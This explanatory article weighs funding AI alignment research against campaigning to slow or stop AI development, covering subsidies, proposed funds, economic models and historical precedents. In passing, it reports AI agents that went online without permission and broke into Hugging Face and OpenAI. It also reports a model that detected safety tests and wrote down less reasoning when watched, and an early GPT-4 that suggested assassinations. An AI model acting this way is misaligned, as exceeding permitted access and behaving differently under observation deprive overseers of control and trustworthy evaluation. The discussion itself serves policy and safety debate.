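# Funding alignment research or opposing AI development: which does more for AI safety

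## The two strategies and how they can be compared

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm, including catastrophe. People who want to help can spend money and time on two main strategies. The first is supporting alignment research, which is technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, even when people cannot check the result. The second is opposing AI development, which means trying to slow, restrict or stop it by political, legal or social means. The developers are the companies that train the most advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

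The choice differs for donors, campaigners and governments. A donor with a million dollars can pay a few alignment researchers or fund a group that lobbies for a halt to AI development. *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024), a post on a forum for people who try to give where it does the most good, favored lobbying. A campaigner with free evenings and weekends must decide whether to ask legislators to fund research or to restrict AI companies. A government can do both, since it holds a budget and writes the law, though its ministers have limited attention.

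Funding for alignment research is no longer small. Resolution, a new alignment organisation outside the big AI companies, raised $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving within its first couple of months, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of funding depends on AI companies listing their shares.

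### Alignment research and the danger behind it

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment as the extent to which AI systems "act in a way that the developer intended". Some technical work changes the system itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, people compare a system's answers, and further training pushes it towards the kind they prefer. Other work tries to find out whether a system is fit to release, without changing it. Testers probe it for dangerous abilities, and interpretability researchers look inside the trained network for the computations that produce its behaviour. Some researchers deliberately build small misaligned systems, called model organisms, to study how misalignment arises.

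It matters whose intentions a system follows. OpenAI gave its GPT-4 model one round of RLHF to make it helpful to users and a later round to make it harmless. Guest and colleagues quote a tester who used the version from between the two rounds. When he played an activist who wanted to slow AI down, it named leaders of the field and suggested assassinating them. That version followed its user's intentions closely, but OpenAI would not have wanted to sell it.

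Guest and colleagues distinguish two kinds of large-scale risk that alignment could reduce, misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person asks for help with something like a biological weapon, and a system aligned with its developer refuses. Alignment gives no protection if the developer is the one with bad intentions. In an accident, the system does something that nobody wanted. Accidents are the main source of worry about catastrophe. The argument is roughly that training rewards behaviour people can see and score, so a system can end up with a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. A system able to plan may deceive people to pursue that goal. If it is also far better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning, they may be unable to undo what it has done.

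No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of this kind, and some people in the industry, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, think the fear is overblown. But smaller failures have happened. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had gone online without permission. Swarms of OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face and into OpenAI itself without alerting any human, according to KIOS's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026).

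Checking for such behaviour in advance is also getting harder, because good behaviour in a test is weak evidence about a system that can detect that it is being tested. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's model Astra could detect about half the time that it was undergoing a safety test. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading.

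Many alignment researchers work for the companies whose products worry them. One reason is commercial, since a chatbot that does what its maker intends is a better chatbot, and people will pay more for it. RLHF, for example, makes a system better at summarising text as well as more willing to decline harmful requests. People in the field call the performance, money or time lost in aligning a system an "alignment tax"; where alignment improves the product, the tax is negative. Another reason is access. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports OpenAI's argument that developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs large-scale computing and advanced models, though OpenAI also called independent research "essential". A third reason is the companies' origins. Guest and colleagues note that concern about large-scale AI risk played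 some part in the founding of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

Capability research, by contrast, is work that makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its effect on safety. The distinction between it and alignment research is not always clear, since one technique can serve both purposes.

### Forms of subsidy

A subsidy here means money, computing power or tax relief from an outside source that makes alignment research cheaper for whoever does it.

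- Grants to outside researchers go to universities, nonprofits and individuals. Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents, runs on a $36 million grant.
- Grants to developers, or investment in them, put the money where the advanced models are. Most of the $580 million that Anthropic raised in an early funding round came from people who believed its pitch about safety, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* recounts. An investor of this kind pays for the whole company, capability research included.
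- A tax credit would let a company subtract part of its spending on alignment from its tax bill, much as many countries already do for research in general. Tax officials would then have to decide what counts as alignment.
- Computing power can come as donated time on a cloud provider's machines, which suits academics who could never afford to run large experiments.
- Public funds can pay for any of these.

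The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute, combines several of them. It began with £15 million, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the launch came a week after the White House had called for similar funding. The UK government offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million of computing credits from Amazon's cloud business, and private venture capital for companies that sell alignment products. By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million for some 60 projects in eight countries, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A developer can evidently give subsidies as well as receive them. The government also promised a second round for that summer, but applications have since closed, and the UK AI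 Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* calls a similar programme in 2026 unlikely.

### Forms of opposition

Opposition runs from social disapproval to international law.

- Stigma makes the work less respectable. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a sellout for joining Anthropic, in an interview that carries the title *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*.
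- Licensing requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before it trains or releases a system.
- Limits on data centres and chips act on the machinery. A plan for a joint US–China deal, which Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends, would make chip factories, large buyers and data centres register and submit to inspection. The chips would eventually carry software with which either government could halt them.
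- A pause is a halt to training or deploying more capable systems, for a fixed time or until a safety condition is met.
- A treaty binds several countries to the same limits, so that none of them has to hold back alone.
- A ban makes it illegal to build some class of system, with no end date.

Campaigners also differ over who should stop, and when. A unilateral stop is a halt by one company or country whether or not its rivals halt. In March 2026 the group StopTheRace.ai announced a protest to ask each company for a milder commitment, a promise to stop if every other company agreed to stop too, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026). "Pacing", a term that became common in September 2026, is milder still and means slowing without stopping. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier the companies would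 be pacing, but he still preferred the word to "pause".

Rodriguez points out that if development of more powerful systems stopped tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini exactly as they do today.

Some items on the list oppose AI development outright, and others allow it under conditions. A useful test is whether a developer can earn permission to proceed. Under the licensing that Guest and colleagues discuss, a regulator could block a system that poses more risk than society will accept, and the developer could release it after reducing the risk enough. Most countries regulate medicines this way. A ban gives developers no way to earn permission. A pause may be conditional or may amount to a ban. PauseAI US wants a treaty to halt the most advanced development until it is safe to continue, which is a condition, but if nobody can say what evidence would meet it, the pause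 will work like a ban. Licences and bans are both opposition in the broad sense, since both restrict what developers may do. A person can still favour licensing and want advanced AI built, and Guest and colleagues recommend licensing alongside alignment funding.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) makes a finer division, into safety progress (the ability to develop new capabilities safely), risk evaluation (the ability to track how dangerous a given development is) and capability restraint (the ability to hold development back when safety requires it). Funding alignment research mainly buys safety progress, and opposing AI development mainly seeks capability restraint. Risk evaluation serves both strategies, because a licensing regulator needs the same tests as an alignment researcher.

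### What "more effective" can mean

Comparing the strategies takes a few terms from economics and from charity evaluation.

Tractability is how easy it is to make progress on a problem. For example, a bill that half a parliament already supports is more tractable than a treaty that no government has proposed. In a 2024 essay, Westover divides tractability into how hard it is to get people to adopt a strategy and how hard it is to carry the strategy out. He treats both as separate from how much good the strategy would do once in place.

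The marginal effect of a strategy is what the next dollar or hour spent on it achieves, as opposed to its total effect. If a field has nine good projects and all nine already have grants, a tenth grant achieves little, however valuable the field is.

Additionality is the share of subsidised work that would not have happened without the subsidy. If a foundation pays for ten researchers and a developer would have hired seven of them anyway, additionality is 30 per cent.

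The calculation is also affected by risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each step less dangerous, as when a driver goes faster after fitting better brakes.

"More effective" can mean more safety per dollar, more safety per hour of campaigning, or more safety if the strategy fully succeeds. These measures can favour different strategies. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. A publicly funded research programme has a 50 per cent chance of success and would reduce the risk to 8 per cent if it succeeded. A treaty has a 5 per cent chance of success and would reduce the risk to 2 per cent. The research costs far more money, but the treaty takes far more campaigning.

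| | Research programme | Treaty campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 50% | 5% |
| Fall in risk if it succeeds | 2 points | 8 points |
| Expected fall in risk | 1 point | 0.4 points |
| Money needed | $50 million | $10 million |
| Campaigning needed | 20,000 hours | 200,000 hours |
| Expected fall per $10 million | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Expected fall per 10,000 hours | 0.5 points | 0.02 points |

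The treaty does more good per dollar and would do more good if it succeeded, but research does much better per hour of campaigning. Someone who argues that a treaty would do more good and someone who argues that research is a better use of a volunteer's time could therefore both be right about this case. The ratios are averages over a whole programme, whereas a small donor needs to know the marginal effect, which may be quite different.

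Money and political effort are only partly interchangeable, so the separate ratios matter more than they would if anyone could convert what they had into whatever was scarce. Campaigning can produce a research budget, and money can pay lobbyists. But Leicht, in *The Flood*, observes that only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington can use the fortunes that employees of AI companies are about to receive. He adds that political money stirs up opponents when it flows too narrowly and visibly, and that high-profile spending by the industry has already discouraged some candidates from talking about AI at all. A large enough gift to a small enough field might therefore do harm. Converting political effort into research is also limited, because no number of volunteers can replace a few people who know how to run an alignment experiment.

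### How the question arose

Until 2022, safety advocates mostly set aside the idea of slowing AI. That December, Grace (2022) complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about extinction had "dismissed and ignored" it. In an essay the same year, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked whether safety advocates should treat AI companies as environmentalists treat oil companies. People then began to argue the matter openly, in pieces such as *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* Alexander later wrote that the mood changed in about 2023, once ChatGPT had drawn the public's attention and a global pause seemed less far-fetched. The argument intensified again in late 2026, after the summer's incidents and a call for a slowdown from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other heads of AI companies. On 31 October, Alexander's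 *Against SURA* (2026) criticised the view that companies and countries must "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" whatever their rivals do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, arguing in part that a full-scale campaign of that kind would hurt the fallback plan for a world without a pause, but that a marginal increase in such campaigning might help or hurt. Grace restated her position on 10 November in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). On 28 November, Herd and cousin_it (2026) published *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, an exchange in which they began by disagreeing and ended much closer to agreement.

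## The case for subsidising alignment research

The argument for funding alignment research rests on what the research could achieve and on how few people have a reason to block it.

Alignment research is a small field, so a modest sum would enlarge it a lot. Rich governments spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on other research, while in early 2025 the whole world was probably spending less than half a billion on alignment. With so little funding, many promising projects have never had a grant. An extra dollar should therefore achieve more than it would in cancer research, where thousands of groups have already tried the cheap ideas.

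Subsidising alignment research also doesn't hurt any powerful interest group. A licensing system slows developers down and a limit on chips reduces chipmakers' sales, so both industries have a reason to oppose them. A research grant costs each taxpayer very little, and nobody hires a lobbyist to stop it. Even the Trump White House, which has resisted most regulation of AI, called for alignment funding in July 2025.

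AI developers want the results of alignment research. When OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the UK's Alignment Project, it said that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe. The UK AI Security Institute also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the fund's backers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) offers an economic model of why such companies care about safety. A firm that builds a product on someone else's AI model bears a cost when the model misbehaves, so it will pay more for access to a safer one, and the model's maker profits. Competition among the firms that buy access generally increases the maker's investment in safety. The economic model leaves out catastrophic risk, which matters most here. Preventing a catastrophe benefits everyone, including people who never paid for access, so a company cannot charge for most of that benefit. Supporters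 of subsidies can reply that public money should pay for this kind of prevention.

A country can fund alignment research without an agreement with its rivals. It gets the research even if they fund none, and if it publishes the results, they can use them too. Britain, for example, was able to start the Alignment Project without waiting for the United States or China. By contrast, a country that halts AI development alone may fall behind, and it gains little safety if its rivals carry on.

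### Fox's Global Alignment Fund

Philip Fox, who works on AI policy at the Berlin think tank KIRA Center, turned these points into a proposal in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (March 2025). He thought costly safety policy had little chance until AI drew more public attention.

Fox compares AI with the risky mortgage business before the financial crisis. Warren Buffett warned about derivatives in 2003, and a Citigroup employee warned executives about the bank's mortgage operations in 2007, but neither regulators nor executives acted in time. In cases like these, a product makes money while only insiders see the danger. A politician who restricts it can expect blame for stifling innovation and little credit for preventing a disaster that nobody expected. With AI, politicians also fear losing a race against other countries. Fox cites a 2024 survey in which 75 per cent of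 American adults preferred safe development to racing, but he thinks people did not care enough to put the subject on the political agenda.

Fox expected a "wake-up moment" within one to three years, which might be a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, widespread job losses or something nobody had predicted. But he did not want to wait for it, because AI companies have a reason to make themselves hard to regulate in the meantime. Armed forces, critical infrastructure and the economy could come to depend on them, as the economy depended on certain banks in 2008. If AI systems began to improve themselves, development could also move faster than governments usually respond.

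A research fund is easier to pass. Fox would present it as protection against threats to national security, such as engineered pandemics, which politicians of any party want to prevent. It is cheap and restricts no one, so it does not need a large public movement behind it. Countries without advanced AI companies could join in exchange for access to models, and Fox hoped the fund might eventually set a precedent for cooperation between the United States and China. He left the form open, suggesting that governments could pool their money in an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre, pay for separate projects, or offer tax credits.

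He starts with eleven countries that had set up or promised AI safety institutes, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, India and Japan. Their total spending on research and development (R&D) ranges from 0.65 per cent of GDP in India to 4.93 per cent in South Korea. Using an average of about 3 per cent gives his result.

| Step | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Combined GDP of the eleven countries | $60 trillion |
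| All R&D, at about 3% of GDP | $1.8 trillion |
| The governments' share, at 20% | $360 billion |
| 1% of the governments' share | $3.6 billion |

Fox put global spending on alignment at no more than $400 million a year. He took an estimate of $176 million for philanthropy, industry and universities, added $100 million for the safety institutes, and left a generous margin. The fund would add nine times his upper figure, or about thirteen times the total without the margin. Spending has grown since then, so both multiples would be lower today.

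Unless a government raises its total research budget, the one per cent must come from other fields, such as cancer or battery research, which also have lobbyists. The sum is also large for this field. According to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Fox's fund would spend more than that, although eleven countries would share the cost. A national commission had urged the government to reach $16 billion by that year for the sake of American leadership in AI. Congress did not provide that much, so it may not provide much for alignment either.

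Public money for AI and science exists. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reported that the White House promised the $5 billion for using AI in research, which is a different purpose from making AI safe. The pledge came while lawmakers were questioning the White House science adviser about cuts to research funding.

The Alignment Project is the closest thing so far to the fund Fox wanted. The UK AI Security Institute has raised £27 million (about $36 million) for it in total, which is 1 per cent of what Fox wanted every year. The project's history fits his claim that governments can start such a fund without a political fight, but it is still unknown whether they would pay for one a hundred times larger.

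Fox does not assume that alignment is solvable. He argues that if a major effort produced nothing, scientists could tell policymakers so, which would be important for them to know. A government that had spent billions on alignment and failed would have a much stronger reason to restrict AI than one that had never tried.

This is a good point, but it only holds if people can recognise failure. Researchers who have not solved a problem can nearly always ask for five more years, and a company with a product to sell can call a partial solution good enough. People would also have to learn of the failure before anyone built a system that needed the missing solution. A government that accepted the finding would then need the political and technical means to stop development, which funding research does nothing to create.

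### The position after the summer of 2026

The public has become concerned about AI roughly when Fox expected. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to discourage politicians from regulating AI. The fund reported no new donations in the last quarter before October 2026, and its candidates faced voters who wanted regulation. Meanwhile, rival funds that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign money.

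This weakens one part of Fox's argument. He recommended research spending for a period when stronger measures could not pass. If they now can, the fund has to be judged against them on merit. His other reasons still apply, since grants remain cheap and need no treaty.

Supporters have also begun to cite the summer's incidents as a reason to fund research. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* asks Congress to pay for "assurance science", which includes alignment, interpretability and defences against attacks on AI systems. OpenAI never instructed its agents to break into Hugging Face, so there was no faulty line of code to correct. Engineers can inspect and revise each line of ordinary software, but they can only steer what a trained network learns. The group argues that this makes the research unusually hard and that competition pushes companies to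 spend on more capable models instead, so the market will provide too little of it. As precedents for public spending, the group cites the Human Genome Project and grants from the National Institutes of Health, which it credits with increasing biotechnology patents without displacing private investment. It wants Congress to pass the Reliable AI Research Act and to build on AI Forge, a new programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

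Other supporters appeal to people who want more AI. The Federation of American Scientists argues for federal research on the grounds that unpredictable failures threaten security and hold back beneficial uses. In the UK government's February announcement, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan called trust one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption and said alignment research "tackles this head-on". This argument widens the coalition considerably. It may also affect which projects get money, because a minister who wants hospitals to adopt AI next year has more use for research that reduces chatbot errors than for research on deception by future systems.

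### The comparison with clean energy

Some supporters think subsidies could eventually make themselves unnecessary. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, written in early 2025 for American conservatives, argues that alignment can become a competitive advantage. Its example is the F-16 fighter. Military leaders at first thought the plane's lightweight design was naive, but air forces around the world bought it because it performed better. AE Studio does alignment research and would be a candidate for the subsidies, which is a reason to check its argument carefully.

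For a more general audience, the company compares alignment with clean energy. For decades, people dismissed solar power as an expensive luxury. It cost about $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30, after research, government support and growing production. In 2015 the conservative city of Georgetown, Texas, chose renewable electricity because it offered lower and more stable costs. Subsidised research could similarly reduce what alignment costs developers, who would eventually adopt it because customers prefer the result. Training on human feedback has already followed roughly this path.

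AE Studio suggests three ways to start.

- The government could give computing credits, grants or preference in contracts to companies that use the best alignment methods, without penalising those that do not.
- AI agents could do alignment research in large numbers. The company thinks this would be worth the cost even if only about 1 per cent of their output was remotely useful.
- Data centres on federal land could have to reserve a share of their computing power for alignment research that does not hold capabilities back.

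The comparison with solar power is imperfect because alignment has no single, universally accepted measure like cost per watt. That number lets a funder see which of two laboratories is making progress, and lets a city choose solar power without understanding semiconductors. A model's score on a safety test can rise because the model has become safer or because it has become better at recognising tests. Researchers can measure narrower things, such as how often a model resists attempts to trick it, or how often an investigator finds a flaw that colleagues planted in a model. But nobody knows how well these results predict the behaviour of a much more capable system. What researchers need to measure can also change, because each new generation of AI can present problems that the last one did not.

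The lack of a measure also affects what the market rewards. Solar electricity runs a refrigerator as well as coal power does, so the buyer can take the cheaper one. But a buyer may be unable to tell an aligned AI system from one that only appears aligned until something goes wrong. Competition would then push developers towards the appearance of alignment, which could be cheaper to produce. This is a limited problem for ordinary reliability, because customers notice a system that keeps making mistakes. It is much more serious for a system that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do harm, which is the kind of failure behind most fears of catastrophe.

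Sceptics also dispute what the subsidies did for solar power. They point out that people like to credit policy for technical progress that might have come anyway from better materials, general advances in manufacturing and ordinary commercial demand. On this view, anyone who uses solar as a model first has to show that subsidies caused the fall in price.

Evidence suggests that subsidies contributed substantially to the fall in the cost of solar panels. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, broke down that fall between 1980 and 2012. Public and private research together contributed most, and after 2001 economies of scale were nearly as important. Policies that enlarged the market played a key role because they gave companies a reason to do their own research and build bigger factories. The study was not an experiment, and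 nobody can observe what would have happened without the subsidies, but its findings make it hard to argue that policy hardly mattered.

Solar power became cheap partly because governments helped people buy panels as well as paying scientists. The equivalent for alignment would be for governments to favour companies with well-aligned systems when awarding contracts, as AE Studio proposes. But procurement officers would need a way to tell which systems are well aligned, and measuring alignment remains a problem. The history of solar power therefore supports funding research into how to measure alignment more than it supports expecting the market to take over soon.

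### How much economists think society should spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has made the best-known estimate. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much of its income a society should give up to make extinction less likely. His simplest version multiplies three numbers:

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

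Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and Jones uses 0.01 as a low value. The risk is a 1 per cent chance of extinction over two decades. When American agencies write safety rules, they value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 per cent of GDP on reducing the risk.

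The full model adds diminishing returns and a limit to what money can achieve. In the baseline, the danger arrives in ten years, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. People care only about their own lives. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
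|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Since nobody knows the right values, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in one-third, mostly where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. If spending were only a fifth as effective as in the baseline, for example, the best level would fall from 15.8 per cent of GDP to zero.

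Jones still held this view in January, according to an interview article for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026). One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, about 86 times Fox's fund. Jones would not name an exact figure, but he said the right one was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes in general, without the longtermist appeal to the vast number of people who might live in the far future.

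These estimates make a strong case for spending more money on reducing the risk, but a weaker one for spending that money on alignment research. Jones's model would apply equally to paying inspectors to enforce a treaty. He compares the cost with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3 per cent of those at risk. That 4 per cent was lost economic activity, so it resembles the cost of a pause more than a research budget. Jones also assumes a value for how effective the spending would be. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls the productivity of safety research a number "that nobody knows", and someone who thinks it is close to zero can accept Jones's model and still refuse to fund the research.

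*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), another of Li Gan's papers, treats computing power as the scarce resource, since money cannot immediately buy more chips. In its scenario, a developer starts with 50 per cent of its computing power in capability research, 45 per cent serving customers and 5 per cent in safety research. A regulator then moves some of the customers' share to safety, most of it early, so that the knowledge protects everything built later. Customers lose services worth about two months of normal use, and no new capability is delayed. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the danger was lower to begin with. Gan describes these figures as a scenario built on judgements about risk, and they are not forecasts. If alignment research is as productive as he assumes, it could reduce risk substantially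 without any slowdown, but the remaining risk would still be far higher than most people would accept.

Gan also considers taking the computing power from capability research, which would delay new systems, and asks whether this would be cheaper. The answer depends on how much customers gain once that research is finished and its chips are free for other uses. One developer's accounts for 2026 show that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, slowing capability research is the cheaper way to fund more safety research.

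Faster alignment research may also fail to remove companies' reason to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models profit-seeking firms that decide how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed. The danger grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of that knowledge. In this model, racing remains a stable outcome even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can.

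## The case for opposing AI development

Most people who want to slow or stop AI development agree that alignment research is worth doing, but they doubt it will succeed in time, however much money it gets. Delay would give researchers more time and would help every other kind of safety work too. Not building a machine is also the ordinary response when it might kill everyone.

### Problems that money may not solve in time

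*We're not ready*, a forum post about pausing AI, puts the chance of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10 per cent. (Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) Even decades of hard work might not be enough to prepare for it. Preparation would take breakthroughs in alignment, which nobody can schedule, and much better information security, which could take years to build.

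Westover argues that racing also makes alignment research worse. Checking whether a system is hiding the wrong goals takes patient testing, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to test less carefully. Developers also want systems to benefit users but train them on substitutes they can measure, such as hours spent on a platform, and they rely on these substitutes more the faster they go. They are also more likely to believe they have solved alignment when a launch depends on it. Extra funding doesn't relieve these pressures if the launch date stays the same.

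Extra time helps others besides alignment researchers. Legislators could use it to write better laws, and biologists could use it to build defences against engineered diseases. Carlsmith points out that time would matter even if AI systems did most of the alignment research, because those systems would need time too. Some critics of restraint admit that there are realistic scenarios where humanity survives only by slowing down, and Carlsmith says their position on those scenarios amounts to "our plan is to die".

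How useful the extra time is depends on the kind of delay. Westover suggests a government could collect and destroy the specialised chips that AI runs on, which would also end most alignment experiments. He accepts this because he wants the time used to reach a political agreement. Carlsmith would let alignment research on real systems continue, partly because he doubts that a complete halt could last for decades.

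Zvi calls stopping "the obvious, first-level thing to do" for anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone, though people disagree about whether one company should stop while its rivals carry on. Carlsmith thinks a company that might kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as a nuclear plant operator's, and that going ahead without a neutral party's approval should be illegal.

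Safety advocates were slow to ask governments to ban the development of dangerous AI. In *robo's Shortform*, robo (2024) complained that for a decade their answer to how to stop people building dangerous AI had been to research how to build AI. Asking for a ban seemed gauche, and the advocates had no plan ready when the public turned out to be fairly receptive to regulation.

A few people want both a pause and less alignment research. One is Stephen Casper, an AI researcher joining Harvard's school of government, whom Shapira interviewed in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*. Casper is relatively unworried about extinction, but he fears that a handful of companies will hold extremely powerful AI while everyone else grows weaker, which alignment would do nothing to prevent. Shapira also supports a pause, but he thinks the alignment teams are doing too little and begged Casper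 not to campaign against them.

### Grace's reply to the claim that slowing AI is impossible

Grace wrote her 2022 essay mainly for people who feared AI but thought nobody could slow it. She accuses them of a double standard. They had spent about fifteen years trying to design a godlike AI that would be perfectly good, knowing this was absurdly ambitious. Yet when someone suggested stopping the dangerous systems, they dismissed the idea because it would mean coordinating a great many people. Grace's first guess about whether to try slowing AI is a strong "probably", though she does not say that it is easy or certainly right.

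The double standard is partly defensible, because a few willing people can do alignment research without anyone's permission, whereas slowing AI requires changing the behaviour of people who expect to profit from it. But this difference does not make slowing AI harder than controlling a system more intelligent than its makers.

Grace uses "slowing down" broadly, to include cutting general funding for AI, moving researchers from dangerous projects to safer ones, and halting some kinds of work until people can be confident they are safe. Chip sellers could turn customers away, and companies could publish less of the research that helps their competitors. In the 1940s the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues arranged for journals to hold back nuclear research that might have helped Germany.

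She also disputes the idea that people always build a technology if it is valuable enough. Her examples include:

- vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year, which the US drug regulator barred from human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s
- genetic engineering, where researchers organised a moratorium on some early experiments and then agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference
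- nuclear power and fracking
- human cloning and the genetic modification of people
- geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate

Some technologies go undeveloped for years even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial diseases. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

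Coordination usually doesn't need a world government. Almost everyone avoids eating sand because it is bad for them. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even people who find them beautiful, because it would look odd. Governments can also pass similar laws separately because they have similar interests. If advanced AI would probably kill the people who built it, accurate information about that danger might be enough to stop most of them.

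The comparison with sand applies only to people convinced of the danger. AI companies expect large profits and disagree about the risk, so social pressure and law are more relevant to them. Grace believes people are easier to convince than her colleagues think. In the surveys she cites, the median machine learning researcher gave AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction.

### Whether rivals have to race

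Grace uses a simple game to answer the usual objection that if one country holds back, a less careful one will win. Each of two players decides whether to build advanced AI. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both players lose ten units in a catastrophe. The table shows your average result as one of the players.

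| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

The best choice is to do whatever the rival does, whereas in an ordinary arms race building is better whatever the rival does. With Grace's payoffs, the game becomes an ordinary arms race if the chance of catastrophe is below 45 per cent, and nobody should ever build if it is above 90 per cent.

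Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and the loss from extinction would surely be more than ten times the cost of building the AI. If each player loses 100 units in a catastrophe instead of ten, building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe passes about 8 per cent. But if the rival is building, joining in is still worthwhile until the chance reaches 90 per cent. Taking extinction more seriously therefore greatly strengthens the case for a mutual halt, but in this game it doesn't strengthen the case for stopping alone.

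Carlsmith reaches a similar result using different numbers. He adds that if each side assumes the other will race, both will, so it matters whether they show they are willing to hold back. He says the argument's main weakness is that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may race whatever its rivals do, and may not even want a deal.

Grace also built a more complicated model, in which each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities. In one of her examples, the rival puts everything into capabilities, and unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom. The best response is still to put everything into safety, because half of that work also makes the rival's AI safer. This example supports alignment research as much as it supports slowing down.

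### Cloning and nuclear power as precedents

Human cloning supports Grace's claim that restraint can spread without a binding treaty. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries banned the cloning of people. The United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it in 2005, and the United States still has no federal ban. Even so, nobody has shown that a cloned human exists.

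But few people wanted cloned children. Cloning animals often fails or produces sick offspring, and a country that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for any benefit. AI already earns its makers billions of dollars, and armies want it. A ban on cloning is also easier to define, since a law can forbid doctors to implant a cloned embryo, while there is no equally obvious point at which an AI system becomes too dangerous to build.

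With superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, a single violation of the rule might also be enough to cause the catastrophe. Grace mentions the scientist in China who went to prison for editing the genes of babies, but he harmed only a few people, and other scientists generally still held back.

Nuclear power resembles AI more closely. It is valuable, it has powerful supporters, and reactors are as large, expensive and hard to hide as data centres. Its share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17 per cent in the mid-1990s to about 9 per cent now, partly because of public fear. Germany, for example, sped up its plans to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and shut the last of them in 2023. Economics mattered too. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, as costs rose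 and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected.

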